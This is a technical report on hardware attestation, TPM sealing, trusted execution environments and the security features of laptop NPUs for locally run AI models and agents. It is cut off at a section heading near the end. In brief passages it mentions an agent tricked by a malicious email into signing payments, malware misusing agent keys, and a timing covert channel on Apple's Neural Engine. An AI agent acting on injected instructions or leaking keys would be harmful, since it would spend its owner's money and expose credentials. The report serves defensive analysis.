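# Hardware attestation and key protection for AI models and agents that run on personal computers

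## The chips in an AI computer and the jobs asked of them

Hardware attestation lets a computer give another party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. Key protection keeps cryptographic keys inside a chip, where programs can use but not copy them. Companies already rely on both to encrypt laptop disks and to decide which machines may reach their networks. These techniques now matter for artificial intelligence too, because language models and agents have begun to run on personal computers as well as in data centres. An agent is a program that lets a model choose actions and carry them out through other software.

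Neural processing units (NPUs), processor blocks built for the arithmetic of AI models, appeared in phones before they appeared in PCs, according to Microsoft's *NPU paves the way toward a more intelligent Windows* (2025). By July 2026, companies were adding PCs with NPUs to their fleets. Virtualization Review's *Windows 11 Local AI Brings the NPU into the Enterprise Conversation* describes Windows features that run partly on the laptop and partly in the cloud, and a small language model, Phi Silica, that Microsoft has tuned to run entirely on the laptop.

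Running a model locally saves bandwidth, works offline and can keep private data on the machine. It also puts the model, its keys and its rules within reach of whoever holds the computer. A cloud provider controls the building, the operating system and which staff can log in, whereas people take laptops home.

### What the machine contains

The central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system and ordinary programs. The graphics processing unit (GPU) draws the screen and is good at doing many small calculations at once, so people also run AI models on it. The neural processing unit (NPU) specialises in AI calculations and, according to Microsoft's *All about neural processing units (NPUs)*, does them with less power than the CPU or GPU. The laptops Microsoft sells as Copilot+ PCs have an NPU that can perform more than 40 trillion operations a second. According to Microsoft's guidance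 for developers, many NPUs handle only low-precision whole numbers, such as 8-bit integers. Developers therefore often have to convert a model before an NPU can run it.

On most of these laptops, the CPU, GPU and NPU share one main memory. A model with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights) takes about 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 4 gigabytes at half a byte. That is far more than fits inside the processor, so the weights stay in main memory while the model runs. Much of the difficulty in protecting a local model comes from keeping its weights in memory that the operating system controls.

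Software also decides which chip runs a model. A Windows component called Windows ML finds the available accelerators, picks the fastest and loads the vendor's software for it. If that fails, Windows ML falls back to another chip, such as the GPU or the CPU. The same model on the same laptop may therefore use different chips in different runs, so evidence about the NPU alone would not cover every run.

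The remaining part is the security processor, a small isolated processor that holds keys and does cryptography. On a PC it is normally a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, and others, such as Microsoft's Pluton, are built into the main processor. Windows 11 requires a TPM of some kind, according to Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?*. The industry standard for TPMs, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, reached version 185 in March 2026.

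A TPM keeps its own internal state, and the rest of the computer can reach it only through a defined set of commands. It has nowhere near enough memory or speed to run a language model, and it does not observe the NPU. So one part of the machine runs the model, another part signs statements, and ordinary software has to carry information between them. (Vendors differ in what their NPUs add to this.)

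### Three jobs

For example, a company might issue an employee a laptop that runs an 8-billion-parameter language model, which the company licenses from a publisher, and an agent built on that model. The agent can read and send mail, push changes to a code repository and order payments through a payment service.

The hardware in this laptop has three jobs. The first is proving what runs, so that the payment service can check that an order comes from the approved agent on an untampered machine and not from a script that has the agent's password. The second is protecting two kinds of secrets, the agent's credentials and the model's weights. The credentials for mail, code and payments are a few hundred bytes each, and the agent needs them only now and then. The weights run to gigabytes, and the processor reads nearly all of them for every word the model produces. A security processor works well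 for the credentials but is too small to hold the weights.

The third job is enforcing rules, such as requiring a person's approval for any payment above 200 euros or blocking direct changes to the main branch of the repository.

A computer can do one of these jobs well and still fail at the others. A laptop could prove exactly which agent it runs while storing that agent's keys in a readable file. An agent tricked by a malicious email can still sign a payment order with a perfectly guarded key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) also points out that proof alone does not improve security. Whoever checks the evidence must be able to grant or withhold privileges, since results have no effect if they only go into a log nobody reads.

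The word "attestation" has a second meaning that can mislead a buyer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. A TPM can help to show that a particular file was loaded, but not that the model in it performs well or is fair or robust.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. It defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with a policy and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to open a connection or hand over a key.

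In the running example, the laptop is the attester. The verifier might be a service that the company's IT department runs or rents. The payment service is a relying party when it decides whether to accept an order, and so is the mail server when it decides whether to give the agent access. One organisation can fill more than one role.

The verifier relies on two further roles. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that a signing key sits inside genuine hardware. A reference value provider supplies the values that good evidence should contain, such as the hashes of approved firmware. Someone has to keep those values current, and this upkeep probably determines in practice whether a scheme still works after its first year of software updates.

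Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the laptop sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows it to any relying party. In the background-check model, the laptop gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model would be more convenient for an agent that deals with three outside services, because none of them needs to handle TPM evidence. However, the result can become outdated, because a laptop can keep showing it after its software has changed.

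### Measurements, quotes and sealed secrets

The evidence begins with measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or data, recorded before the machine uses it. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of its input. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct an input that produces a chosen fingerprint.

The TPM accumulates measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows only one way to change a PCR other than resetting it, an operation called extending:

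PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Suppose a register holds zeros at power-on. Fixed startup code hashes the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), extends the register with that hash, m1, and only then runs the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, whose hash is m2. The register now holds H(H(0 || m1) || m2). The same two hashes in the opposite order would have given a different value.

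Suppose malware has replaced the bootloader. The startup code records the false bootloader's hash before it runs. The malware can extend the register further, but to return it to the expected value, it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen output, which nobody can do. This protection depends on the startup code, which nothing earlier has checked. Such a component is called a root of trust, and the Trusted Computing Group says that roots of trust "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable".

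Measurement does not block anything. The standard lets a machine enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Another component has to supply the TPM with the values to record, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* describes boot measurement as covering firmware and other boot components. The PCRs will not reflect an eight-billion-parameter model file on the disk unless a program that the chain already covers hashes the file and extends a register with the result.

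Because a PCR compresses a history of measurements into one number, the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A verifier replays the log, checks that it leads to the reported PCR value, and then judges each entry. It can judge an entry by its hash or, where the machine has recorded who signed the code, by the signer. Checking the signer is easier when a publisher ships a new version every month. But a reputable publisher may sign a version that has a security hole, and the verifier also needs the hash to reject only that version.

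To get this information off the machine in a form that others can believe, the TPM produces a quote:

quote = signature over (PCR values, nonce)

The nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier sends to the laptop. Software on the laptop passes it to the TPM, which signs it together with the PCR contents. The verifier then checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent. Without the nonce, a compromised laptop could replay a quote from before it was compromised.

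The formula is slightly simplified, because a TPM 2.0 signs a single hash of the selected PCRs rather than their values. Software has to read the values in a separate step, and they may change between the reading and the signing. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the PCRs before and after the quote, or repeating the quote until the values and the hash agree. According to the reference note *TPM2 Quote*, the signed structure also holds clock and restart counters and the TPM's firmware version. The nonce goes into a field for data that the caller supplies.

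The TPM standard prevents malware from writing a false quote and having the TPM sign it. The attestation key, which signs quotes, can sign only hashes that the TPM itself has computed. Genuine TPM statements begin with a fixed header, and the TPM does not approve outside data for signing with this key if the data begins with the same header. A certificate ties the attestation key to real hardware. The manufacturer vouches for a key embedded in the TPM, and a certificate authority uses that to vouch for the attestation key. The authority can do so without revealing which TPM holds the attestation key, which protects privacy because a permanent identifier would let websites and others link a person's activities.

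A quote covers what the machine loaded up to the moment of signing. If an attacker exploits a bug in the agent's code and takes it over an hour after it started, the PCRs do not change.

Sealing uses the same registers without any outside party. The TPM encrypts a secret and attaches a condition:

the secret opens only if PCR_now = PCR_chosen

Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* credits the company with inventing sealing, PCRs and attestation. The use of sealing that most people have encountered is BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. Microsoft lists matching PCR values among BitLocker's requirements. If someone starts the laptop with a different bootloader, a PCR holds a different value and the disk key stays locked. A legitimate firmware update can have the same effect unless someone reseals the key to the new values.

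Sealing protects a secret only until the TPM unseals it. An unsealed disk key, or a key that decrypts model weights, leaves the TPM and enters main memory, where the operating system can read it. The TPM can also hold a signing key under the same PCR condition, and that key never has to leave. The TPM can therefore protect an agent's credentials better than a publisher's weights, because a credential can be a key that signs inside the TPM, while weights have to be in memory for the processor to use them.

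### Shielding a running program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area where hardware shields running code from the main operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment that prevents unauthorised parties from viewing or altering data in use inside it, and from altering its code. The consortium contrasts this with a TPM, which typically protects only keys and cannot run arbitrary programs.

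A TEE is attractive because it shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. On an ordinary laptop, that base includes the whole operating system. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains that a TEE reduces it to the software inside the shielded area and the hardware underneath, leaving out the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor (software that runs and separates virtual machines).

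ANSSI also describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as consisting only of memory and CPU. The Trusted Computing Group notes that machine-learning work also runs on accelerators, so the protection has to extend to them. The consortium's definition does allow a TEE in a GPU or another processor, but a given laptop may not have one that covers its NPU. If it doesn't, the model has to either run on the CPU inside the TEE or give up that protection to use the faster NPU.

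The consortium treats attestation as optional for a TEE and reserves the term "confidential computing" for TEEs that provide it. A vendor's data sheet can therefore truthfully list a TEE that has no means of proving anything to an outsider.

### Who wants protection, and from whom

The device's owner wants the simplest kind of protection, which keeps malware from copying the agent's keys and a thief from reading the disk. Here the owner is the defender, and every mechanism described so far protects the owner's interests.

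An employer wants to keep unhealthy machines away from company data. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes the usual pattern, in which a laptop gets access to company resources after it passes attestation. For attestation when a device joins company management, Microsoft requires a physical machine with a TPM 2.0, and virtual machines fail even if they have a virtual TPM. On a company-owned laptop, the employer may need to guard against the employee. When employees bring their own laptops, the employer is asking for evidence from a machine it doesn't own, and the owner may want to hide something, such as an unapproved program or a security setting turned off because it was slow.

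The model publisher's request is the hardest to meet. Birkholz and colleagues give an example use of attestation in which a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model in its devices and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The protected part of the device first proves its state to the manufacturer's server, which then releases the model or a key to decrypt it. In the running case, the adversary is the company that bought the laptop, paid for the licence and employs the administrator.

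For a remote service, such as the payment provider, who owns the laptop matters less than whether the system at the other end of the connection has changed since it received its credentials. An ordinary certificate cannot show this. The IETF draft *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) observes that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate, and proposes attestation to provide the missing evidence. The owner could be a victim of malware that orders false payments, or an adversary who has modified the agent to get around a spending limit.

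The consortium's list of possible unauthorised parties includes system administrators, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust machines on its own premises and distrust identical machines that belong to others. Saying that a laptop has a TPM is therefore an incomplete security claim unless it also specifies whom the TPM is meant to protect, and from whom.

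### Four levels of attacker

| Attacker | Example on the company laptop | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malicious program | A trojan inside a downloaded software package | Whatever the employee's account can read and run |
| Administrator or kernel control | Malware that exploits a flaw in a driver | The operating system, its memory and its security settings |
| Owner | A company that wants to copy the licensed weights | The firmware settings, the boot disk, the operating system and the calendar |
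| Machine open on a bench | A thief or a laboratory with probes | The wires, the memory chips and the ports |

The distinction between the first two rows follows Microsoft's criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch. Microsoft commits to stopping a program without administrator rights from tampering with the kernel or with other users' data. But Windows normally lets any program the employee starts read the employee's own files, so if the agent keeps its payment key in a settings file, a trojan can take it without further privileges.

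Microsoft does not treat the main kernel as protected from an attacker with administrator rights. Its criteria state that "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary", because administrators can already turn off security features and uninstall patches. The remaining software barrier is virtualization-based security (VBS), which uses the hypervisor to keep a second, smaller kernel and a few protected programs apart from the main system. In October 2024 Microsoft added this boundary to those for which it promises to fix reported breaches, which indicates what the design should withstand but not how well it does. An attacker in the kernel also cannot read a private key out of the TPM, but can send it commands, and a signing request from malware may look the same at the TPM's interface as one from the agent.

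An owner who is after the weights ranks above an attacker with kernel control, even though both can run any code they like, mostly because the owner has more time and faces no opposition. Malware has to survive on a machine whose user wants to remove it. The owner can reboot into another operating system at will, and can run the approved software for months while looking for a vulnerability. Measurement gives some protection, because a modified operating system produces different PCR values, so sealed secrets stay locked and an honest verifier rejects the machine.

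An attacker who opens a laptop on a workbench can use hardware tools but doesn't always have the owner's other advantages. A thief, for example, may lack the employee's password. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects trusted execution environments (TEEs) to address basic physical attacks, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips, listening on the wires between components or plugging a hostile device into a USB-C port, though it warns that the degree of protection varies with the chip. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open or reading it with electron microscope probes.

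## Checking what the AI accelerator itself can do

On the company laptop, the security processor signs statements and the NPU runs the model. Attestation would be simpler if the NPU could record which firmware it loaded and sign a report that the payment service could check. Some data-centre accelerators already do this. Makers of laptop NPUs mostly advertise speed, so anyone who wants security details has to look in driver source code, kernel documentation and platform guides.

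Platform guides are the easiest of these to misread, because a laptop can have secure boot, encrypted memory and a good TPM without any of them covering the NPU. It therefore helps to ask the same six questions about each accelerator:

1. Does the chip refuse to run firmware that the vendor has not signed?
2. Does anything measure that firmware, so that a record of its hash remains?
3. Does the accelerator hold an identity key of its own?
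4. Does it have protected storage, where it can keep a secret that the operating system cannot read?
5. Does it keep one program's data away from other programs?
6. Can it give signed evidence about itself to an outsider?

The accelerator's firmware is the small control program that runs on its own processor. The machine checks the signature and runs the firmware if the check passes, but this doesn't tell anyone outside which version ran. A verifier needs a hash of the firmware, called a measurement, to reject a signed version with a known security hole.

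Broadly, laptop NPUs run only signed firmware and separate their programs well, but they produce no evidence of this that an outsider could check.

The best public evidence of what AMD's and Intel's AI accelerators can do comes from their open-source Linux drivers. The code shows what the hardware does in one real configuration, but the Windows drivers for the same chips are closed source and may use additional commands.

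### AMD XDNA

*AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes AMD's laptop accelerator. The accelerator's main part, the XDNA array, is a grid of small processors. Each column has four compute tiles and one memory tile. AMD's Phoenix and Hawk Point chips have five columns, and Strix Point has eight.

The memory tiles on Strix Point hold 4,096 kilobytes in total, about a thousandth of the 4-gigabyte model in the running example, so no protection inside the NPU could cover a whole model at rest.

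A microcontroller beside the array runs the firmware. It takes commands from the driver, divides the columns among programs and starts their work. To boot it, the driver relies on AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), an isolated processor elsewhere on the chip. Hou (2026), in *accel/amdxdna*, proposed driver changes in March 2026 that show the steps:

1. The driver reads the firmware file from disk and copies it into a buffer in kernel memory.
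2. It gives the PSP the buffer's physical address and size, with a command to validate the image.
3. If the PSP accepts the image, the driver sends a command to copy and start it.
4. The driver waits for the firmware to signal that it is alive.

AMD signs the firmware, and the PSP, a processor that runs outside the main operating system, checks the signature. An attacker who controls the kernel can give the PSP any file, but it should refuse one that AMD has not signed.

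The PSP commands in these patches validate an image, start it, release its memory, and validate a second image called CERT. None of them gives the driver a measurement of the firmware, either as a hash or in a signed report. (In the patches, CERT is a second piece of firmware, not a certificate. It is at most 32 kilobytes plus 256 bytes long, and a newer hardware generation called AIE4 needs it.) The driver can read the running firmware's version number, and it turns on features based on that number. But the number is unsigned and reaches the rest of the system through the kernel, so a compromised kernel could falsify it.

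AMD documents in more detail how XDNA isolates programs. The firmware has one privileged context, called MERT, that handles management commands from the driver. When a program such as the agent's model runner needs the NPU, the driver requests a set of columns from MERT. MERT then creates an unprivileged context, called ERT, for that program alone. Each ERT has its own mailbox for receiving work, and the microcontroller's memory management unit keeps the contexts separate. Phoenix and Hawk Point support six workload contexts at once, and Strix Point supports 16.

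The microcontroller also sets isolation registers that separate the program's columns from neighbouring ones. These registers don't protect main memory, which all the columns share, so each partition also gets a process address space identifier (PASID), a tag sent with its memory requests. The memory hardware uses the tag to look up that process's address map. A request from a photo editor's columns can then reach only the photo editor's pages, even while the agent's model is running two columns away.

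This protects the agent's data from an ordinary malicious program, but gives little protection against an attacker in the kernel, because the kernel sets up the address maps. Programs can also take turns on the same columns. Santan describes how the microcontroller changes the PASID at each turn but mentions no step that clears the tiles' own memory. The firmware may well clear it, but AMD's documentation doesn't specify this. The driver code in Hou also has a mode in which PASIDs are off and it passes a zero instead, so whether PASIDs protect a given laptop depends partly on how its driver is set up.

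The signature check also appears to leave out the code that a program supplies to the NPU. This code consists of an overlay, which configures the columns, and control code, which runs inside the program's ERT context and determines when the array fetches data. The control code sits in a 64-megabyte buffer in main memory that the program can write to directly. Santan mentions no signature on either piece. Unsigned code makes sense for an accelerator that developers are supposed to program freely, but it means that an outsider cannot tell from the firmware's signature which model the NPU is running.

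AMD's chip switches the NPU off when the laptop suspends. When the laptop wakes, the driver reloads the firmware and repeats the handshake. An employee who closes the lid five times a day therefore causes five more firmware loads after boot.

Suppose the IT department has the startup software hash the NPU firmware and extend a PCR with the result. The record is correct at startup, but when the laptop later wakes from sleep, the driver sends the PSP a firmware image again. The PCR still holds the value from startup, and even a new quote with a new nonce will contain that value. If malware has taken over the kernel since startup, it could supply an older image that AMD signed before someone found a vulnerability in it. A signature check alone would accept that image. The PSP might reject old versions, but neither Santan nor Hou describes such a rule.

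The driver could hash the image before every load and extend the PCR each time. The PCR value would then depend on how often the laptop had slept, so the verifier would have to replay the log rather than compare one number. A compromised kernel could also skip the step. It would be better for the PSP to record the hash, since it examines the image after the kernel hands it over, but the published driver has no command for this.

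### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple has come closest to a protected accelerator in a personal computer, but only for a narrow purpose. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a Secure Neural Engine that turns camera images into a mathematical representation of a face on devices with Face ID, or of the user's eyes on the Vision Pro headset. In phone chips from the A11 to the A13, this engine was part of the Secure Enclave, Apple's security processor. Since the A14 and the M1, it has been a secure mode of the Neural Engine that apps also use.

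A dedicated hardware controller switches the engine between tasks from the main processor and tasks from the Secure Enclave. It resets the engine's state at every switch, so the next app should find no data left over from a face scan. In secure mode, the engine can access only certain memory regions, and the data there has its own encryption key.

The Secure Enclave generates its memory keys at random each time the device starts. On the M1 and later chips, it can use two of them, one for its private data and one for data it shares with the Secure Neural Engine. The January edition of *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) still describes this arrangement. For each block the Secure Enclave writes, the hardware encrypts the contents and stores an authentication tag and an anti-replay number. When the Secure Enclave reads the block back, the hardware checks both. If someone has altered the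 memory or put back an old copy, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the machine restarts.

A model publisher would like similar protection for its weights, with a fast accelerator working in memory that the main operating system cannot read. However, Apple describes no way for outside developers to run their own models in secure mode or to place their own data under its key, so the mode is of no practical use for the company's licensed model. The published uses also fit Macs poorly, since Macs have Touch ID rather than Face ID.

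**What the kernel checks.** Apple says much less about how the Apple Neural Engine (ANE) treats ordinary apps. ANE Guide's *Security and isolation*, a 2026 reverse-engineering study of the M1 and M5, explains part of this. Apple's secure boot authenticates the engine's firmware. After that, the kernel driver provides most of the protection, making three checks before a program reaches the engine.

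The driver verifies a cryptographic signature over the compiled program. It checks the file on disk against the system's list of trusted code and ties the copy in memory to that file, so an attacker cannot pass the check with one file and then swap in another. Finally, it compares code-signing identities so one app cannot attach itself to a program that another app has loaded. The engine's own firmware then checks only the structure of the program, such as whether its sections overlap or run past their limits. It does no cryptographic checks itself and relies on the kernel's.

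This is stricter than what AMD documents, since Apple's signature checks extend to the programs that apps submit. But on the M1, an attacker who controls the kernel could presumably bypass all three checks, because they all run in the kernel. The checks also produce no evidence for anyone else, so the payment service has no way to learn that they took place.

The M5 adds a barrier below the kernel that Apple calls an exclave. An exclave is a component that runs separately from the main kernel and can access only the resources explicitly given to it. The M1's driver already contains much of the exclave code, but the functions that would do the work only return zero, whereas on the M5 they are active. The model's program loads and runs inside the exclave, and the kernel can reach it only through a channel that accepts defined types of message. The exclave has access to seven address-translation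 contexts for clients and 32 memory regions.

The researchers found this with System Integrity Protection, Apple's standard lock on system files, switched on, so customers' machines should behave the same way. The exclave does not even give the host detailed performance counters. This isolation could make an M5 noticeably harder to attack from the kernel than an M1. However, ANE Guide reports no attempt to break it, and a well-designed barrier can still have bugs. The guide also lists no interface for an app to request a signed report from the exclave.

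The study also tested what happens when several processes compete for the engine. Three processes ran different models with different inputs and weights, and each compared its output with its own reference result 3,000 times. All 9,000 outputs were correct. The largest relative error was 0.0003, which is ordinary rounding error for 16-bit numbers. In another run, three processes loaded a total of 60 programs, and all 60 still ran afterwards.

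This is good evidence that the engine doesn't accidentally mix up its users. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because all three programs were behaving normally. A hostile program would search memory for leftover data, and the correct answers from these three programs don't show whether it would find any.

The study did find a leak through timing. The M1's engine runs one job at a time, so a program can learn about other programs' activity by measuring how long its own jobs take. In the test, one process repeatedly submitted a tiny matrix multiplication. Its median time per call was 152 microseconds when the engine was otherwise idle and 355 microseconds when another process was using it heavily. Switching the other process on and off produced a matching square wave in the timings.

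The other program causes most of the delay even when its job is small. Its smallest job added about 178 microseconds, and a job roughly 64 times larger raised the median only from 333 to 395 microseconds. Heavy memory copying on the CPU added 4 microseconds, which suggests that the delay comes from the engine's queue. A spying app could therefore tell when the employee's agent was working and roughly how busy it was, but not what it was reading or writing.

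ANE Guide estimates that this channel could carry about 20 to 50 bits a second, based on the shortest bursts the researchers could detect, which lasted 20 milliseconds. The one message they report sending went at 2.5 bits a second, and 14 of its 16 bits arrived correctly. The researchers attribute the two errors to clock drift.

At 50 bits a second, the higher estimate, two cooperating programs would need about 20 years to transfer a 4-gigabyte model but only about five seconds to transfer a 256-bit key. The sending program would already need to have the key, and would normally have easier ways to send it. The channel matters mostly where a sandbox (a restricted environment for a program) has blocked those easier ways, or where the timing of someone's work is itself sensitive. Apple provides no setting that turns the channel off. An app can obscure the timing pattern by batching its requests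 or by submitting dummy work at a constant rate, but this slows the app and uses more battery. The timing measurements are from the M1, so it is unclear how much of the leak remains on the M5.

Apple's Secure Enclave keeps a running hash of its own operating system as it boots and ties certain keys to the result. Apple documents no similar measurement of the Neural Engine's firmware.

### Intel's NPU

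The 2026 version of Intel's Linux driver, *ivpu drv*, covers the company's laptop and desktop chips from Meteor Lake to Nova Lake. How it isolates programs is clear, but how it handles signing is not. Each program that opens the NPU gets its own memory management context, with its own address map. The driver reserves one context for shared use and one for the NPU itself, leaving about 128 for programs. It also limits how many contexts each user can hold, which makes it harder for one user to lock out the others.

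This does the same job as AMD's PASIDs, and its weakness is also that the kernel manages the maps. It needs maintenance too, as Intel has published fixes for NPU driver flaws that could disclose information (Intel, 2025) or give an attacker extra privileges (Intel, 2026).

Whether the chip requires signed firmware is harder to establish. Intel's *ivpu fw*, the driver code that loads the firmware, rejects a file that is too small, has an unknown header version, specifies addresses outside the permitted range, starts outside its own image, or uses an interface that is too old. It then copies the image into memory and marks part of it read-only for the NPU. These checks catch damaged or mismatched files, but none of them involves a signature, so they would not stop someone who wrote malicious firmware with a correct header.

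The hardware could still check a signature after the driver has finished. Intel's *vpu boot api* defines the header of the firmware file, and none of its fields is for a signature, hash or identity key. But those fields take up only about 200 of the header's 4,096 bytes, so a signature could be elsewhere in the header or inside the image. In the boot code for Lunar Lake chips, *ivpu hw 40xx*, the driver writes the firmware's starting address into a register whose name includes the words "verification address", which suggests that something verifies the firmware. However, the driver then sets the register's "done" bit itself, without waiting for a result, so the name may be left over from an earlier design or may refer to a step that software cannot see.

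The same boot code reacts to firewall violations inside the NPU, so the hardware restricts memory access to some extent. The public code does not show what, if anything, checks a signature, so signing is undocumented rather than known to be absent.

When built with its debug option, the Linux driver lets an administrator name a different firmware file to load. This is harmless if the chip checks firmware signatures, but otherwise anyone with administrator rights on such a system could run their own firmware on the NPU. The driver would write the file's name and stated version to the kernel log, but whoever made the file chooses both, and the driver records no hash of the contents.

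Intel's platform-wide material does not fill the gap. The *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* (Intel, 2026) lists Boot Guard, which checks boot integrity, Platform Trust Technology, which provides TPM functions, and the Partner Security Engine. According to IOActive's *Windows 11 Upgrade The Hardware Security Focused Refresh* (2025), the Partner Security Engine hosts the Pluton firmware on Copilot+ PCs. All three features protect the machine's startup or its keys.

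The report's "confidential AI" depends on Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technologies for shielding an application or a virtual machine on the CPU. The NPU has a different role in the report, which is to run AI models that look for malware.

The report also uses "attest" in ways that could mislead someone shopping for an AI laptop. Intel's business platform can attest a device's boot logs, and some processors carry an identifier that lets a customer confirm the chip's manufacturing route. Both may be useful to an IT department, but a chip from a verified factory can still run outdated NPU firmware.

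### Qualcomm's Hexagon

The Hexagon NPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite can work through long jobs with little supervision from the CPU. SemiAccurate's *A Deep Dive Into The Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite SoC Details* (2025) describes an NPU with its own command processor and real-time operating system. Qualcomm rates it at 80 trillion operations a second, up from 45 trillion in the previous generation. Twelve control threads feed eight vector threads and a matrix unit, and programs can start transfers to and from main memory without first switching into the kernel.

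The six questions are more pressing for a processor that has its own operating system and fetches data by itself. The operating system adds code that could contain a flaw, and fetching data requires hardware that limits which addresses the processor can reach. SemiAccurate doesn't identify that hardware for the X2 Elite or describe any signature check, measurement or identity key in the NPU.

Qualcomm advertises security features for its Snapdragon PCs, including a secure processing unit with Pluton, a TEE, run-time memory encryption, and a layered secure boot that validates firmware. The secure boot may well cover the Hexagon NPU's firmware, but Qualcomm describes it as a platform feature and doesn't name the NPU. The memory encryption should help against someone who probes the memory chips, but the Snapdragon chip must decrypt the data for any software allowed to read it, so encryption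 alone doesn't separate one program on the NPU from another.

Guardian, another feature of these laptops, cannot be used to check what firmware the NPU has loaded. It is a management tool that lets a company locate, lock or wipe a laptop remotely through a Qualcomm server. SemiAccurate fiercely criticizes its cost and the involvement of a third party, but the article is plainly an opinion piece.

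### Accelerators that sign their own reports

NVIDIA built attestation into the H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. Each H100 leaves the factory with its own private key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. The GPU measures its firmware at startup. When a verifier sends a nonce, the GPU signs and returns the nonce and its measurements. The verifier traces the signature to NVIDIA's certificate and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware.

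Attestation by an AI accelerator closely resembles a TPM quote, but the report comes from the chip that does the AI calculations. A compromised operating system can block the report but cannot forge it. In the GPU's confidential mode, the hardware also prevents software on the host computer from accessing the GPU's working memory, so the machine's administrator cannot read the weights directly from it.

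Such a report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but does not cover which model is loaded. It also shows only that a genuine GPU answered, so a dishonest machine could forward the nonce to a healthy GPU elsewhere and pass the reply off as its own. To prevent this, the program and the GPU set up an encrypted session as part of the attestation, and the program sends its data only through that session.

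The program at the other end of the session needs protection too, or an attacker could read the data before it is encrypted. Desktop computers fall short here. Intel's TDX Connect links a protected virtual machine to an accelerator, and Intel names NVIDIA's Blackwell generation among the platforms it supports. TDX Connect requires a Xeon 6 processor with performance cores, updated TDX software, an operating system that supports it, and an accelerator that implements TDISP, a standard for connecting devices securely to a TEE. Intel lists that Xeon as a server processor, and the Core Ultra chips in AI laptops don't meet the requirement.

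NVIDIA's closest product to a desktop card with confidential computing is probably the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on the Server Edition. The Workstation Edition has the same type of chip, but NVIDIA may not have enabled the same features on it. Someone buying a workstation for this purpose should get written confirmation that the exact card signs attestation reports and that the exact processor has a TEE able to connect to it. Without such a TEE, a card that signs reports can prove its firmware is genuine, but the prompts and weights still pass through memory that the operating system can read.

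None of the laptop NPUs discussed here has a documented equivalent of the H100's device key. Researchers have designed NPUs with a built-in TEE, but a company that deploys local agents today has to rely on the TPM and the operating system, which provide only indirect evidence about the NPU.

In the table below, "not documented" means that the material discussed above does not show whether the accelerator itself has the feature. The feature may exist, but a verifier cannot base a policy on it.

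| Question | AMD XDNA | Apple Neural Engine | Intel NPU | Qualcomm Hexagon | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only signed firmware? | Yes, the PSP checks it | Yes, through secure boot | Not documented | Not documented; secure boot covers the platform in general | Yes |
| Firmware measured? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Yes |
| Own identity key? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Yes |
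| Protected storage? | Not documented | Encrypted memory in secure mode, for Apple's own tasks only | Not documented | Not documented | Yes, for its key; confidential mode also shields working memory |
| Separates programs' data? | Yes, with columns, contexts and PASIDs | Yes, with kernel checks and, on the M5, an exclave; timing leak on the M1 | Yes, with one memory context per program | Not documented | Yes, and from the host in confidential mode |
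| Evidence for an outsider? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Yes, a signed report |

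## Storing an agent's keys so that they cannot be copied

The NPUs in today's laptops offer outside developers no documented place to keep a secret, so an agent's keys have to be stored elsewhere on the machine. They are often kept in ordinary files in the user's folder, which malware has started to collect. The security processor is a much better place, because it can create a key that no program can read. But it signs whatever an authorised program sends it, so malware or an agent that someone has tricked could still misuse the key.

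### What a local agent holds

The agent on the company laptop may hold four kinds of secrets. An API key is a long random string that a service issues once and then accepts from any program that sends it. A login token works the same way, but only for a limited time after the employee signs in. In a browser, it is usually a session cookie. A signing key is the private half of a key pair, which the agent uses to sign messages so that the service can check the signatures with the public half. Many agents also keep memory files with notes on past conversations and tasks, and an agent that encrypts these files needs a key for them.

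API keys and most login tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds a copy. A bound credential works only with a private key held in particular hardware. A signing key can be the basis of a bound credential only if it isn't stored in a file that a thief can copy.

### Thefts from agents' files

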